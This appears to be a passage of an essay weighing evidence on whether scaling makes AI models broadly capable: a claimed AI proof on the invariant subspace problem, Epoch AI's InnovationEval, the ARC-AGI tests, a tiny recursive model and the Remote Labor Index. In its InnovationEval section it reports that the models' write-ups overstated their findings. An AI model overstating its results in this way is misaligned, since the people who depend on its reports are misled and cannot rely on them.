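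In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without such a subspace in the wider class of Banach spaces, which left the Hilbert case open. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew it after a gap was found. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each wrote a paper that also argued for yes. A model that only repeated what it had read would probably have given the wrong answer.

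The right answer is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper, written under Claude's name, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. The construction starts with nilpotent operators, which turn everything into zero when applied enough times. For example, one such operator moves each number in a list of three one place to the right and puts a zero in front, so (a, b, c) becomes (0, a, b), then (0, 0, a), then (0, 0, 0). Claude extended operators of this kind on larger and larger finite spaces, took the limit, and proved by contradiction that the limit has no invariant subspace.

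Part of the idea came from another AI result. In October OpenAI had solved an easier problem about hyperinvariant subspaces, which must stay invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. (Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result.) OpenAI's construction separates its blocks with projections P that commute with the operator T. But the range of each projection is an invariant subspace, because if x is in the range, then Px = x, so Tx = TPx = PTx, which is in the range too. The construction therefore couldn't settle the harder problem. Claude was already working on the proof when it read OpenAI's construction on 5 November. By 14 November it had found another approach, which links copies of the same block through small perturbations.

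A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement expresses the intended problem. To check this, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) unfolded every definition and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. The auditors also rebuilt the proof and ran it through three independent checkers. When they deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, the proof failed as it should.

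### How far the proofs answer the critics

These two results are hard to reconcile with the view that broad training produces only coverage. Neither problem had a stored answer, and specialists had worked on both for decades. Claude is also a family of general-purpose models, unlike AlphaProof, which worked only on formal mathematics. However, Anthropic has not disclosed how much extra mathematical training the internal version had, so that model may be less general than the rest of the family.

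The models probably recombined known ideas to some extent, but that is also true of most human mathematics. The 3-SAT paper cites 92 works, on subjects that include satisfiability, tensors and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Few people know all of these fields well, so broad reading may have made the discovery possible. The references can't prove this, because Anthropic's researchers and Claude reworked the paper afterwards. Two companies' models found the result in the same month, which suggests that published work had already brought it within reach.

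The invariant subspace proof is also some evidence of fast learning. OpenAI's construction was weeks old, so it was almost certainly not in Claude's training text. Claude read it after starting work on the proof, saw how to use it and overcame its main limitation within nine days. It is unclear how much progress Claude had already made by 5 November, but it learned a new technique from a single source and then extended it, as a good research student does.

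However, companies seldom list the problems their models fail to solve, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. Two successes would be much weaker evidence if they came from 300 attempts rather than three. People had also posed both problems precisely long ago, so the proofs don't show whether a model can come up with a question worth asking.

The results also don't show how much scale was necessary. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the model's size, and 14 million tokens is a lot of computation for one question. A smaller model might have succeeded with ten times as many tokens, or not at all. The results do weaken Kriuk's complaint that scaling leaves the adapting to people, since nobody intervened during the search for the 3-SAT algorithm.

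### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested originality in another field and got a much less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which a model has to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that fails a programming problem may receive only a score of zero for the whole attempt. Under SDPO, the model also sees feedback such as an error message. Given that feedback, it assigns different probabilities to the tokens of its failed attempt, and training moves the model towards those probabilities.

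OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, although their experiments used thousands of dollars of computing time. If SDPO had raised a score from 40 to 60, these models would have raised it to 43 and 40.4. Their write-ups also overstated their findings, which is a serious fault when nobody else checks the work.

Two newer models already knew about SDPO from their training and did better, but they still did not fully solve the task, so finding the right idea can't have been the only difficulty. Getting a new training method to work takes many small decisions that papers often leave out, and a mistake in any of them can hide the method's benefit. The newer models may also have done better simply because they were more capable, so their results don't show how much knowing about SDPO helped.

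InnovationEval is a hard test in one respect, because it compares models' work with a successful paper. Most research ideas fail, and an average human researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of SDPO. The test has also used only one target technique so far, and the two models that had to work without knowledge of SDPO are older than the GPT-6 family. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities needed for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI's result is therefore good evidence that general models of mid-2026 could not reliably do this kind of research, but it is a poor guide to what models will do in 2027.

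The test only partly supports the case against scale. More training on more text had not made these models good at inventing training methods, but nobody has shown that a smaller or more specialised system does better at the same task.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

Research problems take days or weeks and draw on a great deal of knowledge, whereas the ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet started in 2019, are meant to isolate the ability to learn something new. Each puzzle in the first two versions usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to colour in any area that a line encloses.

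The puzzles' design follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. They require only basic notions that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so extra knowledge should bring little advantage. Three examples are too few for slow learning by repetition. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are not public.

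ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, also reports what each model costs to run. Its figures up to early 2026 show how quickly both measures changed:

| Test | Model | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, high compute | December 2024 | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 96.0% | $7.17 |
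| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

GPT-4o, which was pretrained on a huge scale but did not reason at length, scored only about 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. So pretraining alone did not produce the ability to solve the test's puzzles, and most of the rise in scores came after developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The cost of a high score then fell about 600-fold in fourteen months. That cost covers only the computing used during the test and leaves out any earlier training on similar puzzles, so the fall does not show that models became 600 times more efficient at learning.

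ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes that kind of preparation harder. Players get small games without instructions and have to find out what the controls do and how to win. Their score depends on how many actions they take compared with people. Human testers could complete every game, but the leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are not evidence of the limits of scaling.

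### A model with seven million parameters

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published *Less is More*, which describes the Tiny Recursive Model. It was built for such puzzles and has only seven million parameters, a ten-thousandth as many as Chinchilla. The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. A single two-layer network does all of this, so the model gets its depth of computation from repetition instead of size.

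The small network scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of that year's leading models, scored 37 and 5 per cent. Making the small network deeper lowered its accuracy on a related set of sudoku puzzles, apparently because it began to memorise its few training examples. For this kind of problem, a large model was not needed to reach the level of mid-2025, and a larger one could do worse.

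But the small model learned differently from a person. It trained for about three days on ARC puzzles and up to 1,000 altered copies of each, made by swapping colours or by turning and flipping grids. This training included the example pairs from the puzzles it would have to solve. The model needs training on a new puzzle before it can attempt it, whereas a language model can read three examples it has never seen and try to answer immediately. The small model can also only do the kind of puzzle it was trained for.

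This makes the model awkward evidence for both sides. Defenders of scaling have to accept that a tiny network beat models that cost vastly more to train. But the network has almost no adaptability, so its success is also a problem for critics who regard ARC-AGI as a test of that ability. Within four months, a general model had scored about ten times as high on ARC-AGI-2. The small model's design may still be useful, since a developer could improve a much larger network by building in the same repeated revision of a draft.

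### Varied paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests breadth and depth together. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11 hours. Human judges compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

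The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody could have prepared a separate trick for every project, so the rise is good evidence that general training, together with better post-training and tools, carries over to unfamiliar jobs.

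It is less clear that the models learn on the job. Each project starts fresh, with its own brief and files, whereas a freelancer often benefits from remembering what a client disliked last time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, even though the two models in the title lead its capability index. An employer's standard includes knowing how the organisation likes things done, which a new employee learns within weeks.

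### Do models go deep only where answers can be checked?

The contrast between the proofs and the research test fits the popular explanation that models become deep in fields where a program can check answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Belova and colleagues instead attribute models' depth in mathematics and programming to those fields' explicit rules and building blocks. They doubt that a larger model trained on ordinary text would reliably discover such building blocks by itself. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in mathematics because a proof language provides both a set of concepts and a way to check each step.

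The mathematical results fit both, since Lean lets a model practise on theorems and discard failed ideas while it works on an open problem.

The research test fits Belova's account less well. Machine learning has plenty of explicit concepts, from probability theory to program code, so on that account models should be fairly deep there. Researchers can also check a new training method by running it and measuring the score. But that takes hours of computing, and luck affects the result, while a proof checker gives a definite verdict without an experiment. A budget of a few thousand dollars doesn't buy many training runs. The explanation still holds if it is restated to say that depth requires checks that are cheap and decisive, as well as possible in principle.

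Having an easy way to check answers seems to help mostly when a model can train on tasks that have one. Checking an ARC-AGI grid has always been trivial, yet GPT-4o failed nearly every puzzle. Scores rose only when developers trained models to reason on tasks with checkable answers. ARC-AGI-3 fits this explanation because its games are new to the models, which therefore can't practise them in advance.

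The Remote Labor Index is the clearest evidence against the view that models improve only where answers are checkable. No program can decide whether an animation would satisfy a client, but success rates rose about 16-fold. Some parts of the work are checkable, such as whether a game runs or a floor plan has the right dimensions, and skill at these parts may explain some of the rise. Training on checkable tasks may also teach habits that are useful everywhere, such as planning and looking for one's own mistakes. The remaining failures, and those Hong found, are compatible with a gap between checkable and uncheckable work, but they don't show that the gap is growing.

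How easily a new idea can be checked also affects whether people notice it. A proof checker can confirm a new theorem within hours, but a new idea in history or economics might take ten years to win acceptance, whoever had it. If a model had proposed a deep idea in one of those fields in 2026, it would be hard to tell from the many plausible but worthless ideas that models also produce. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from our limited ability to recognise deep ideas.

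A better test would compare a subject that has explicit rules with one where answers are easy to check. Tax law has explicit concepts and rules, but many disputed cases have no answer that a program can confirm. Predicting which of two headlines more people will click on has no worked-out theory, but the answer can be checked quickly and with certainty. If Belova and colleagues are right, training on explicit concepts should produce more depth in tax law, whereas if checking matters more, models should get further with the headlines.
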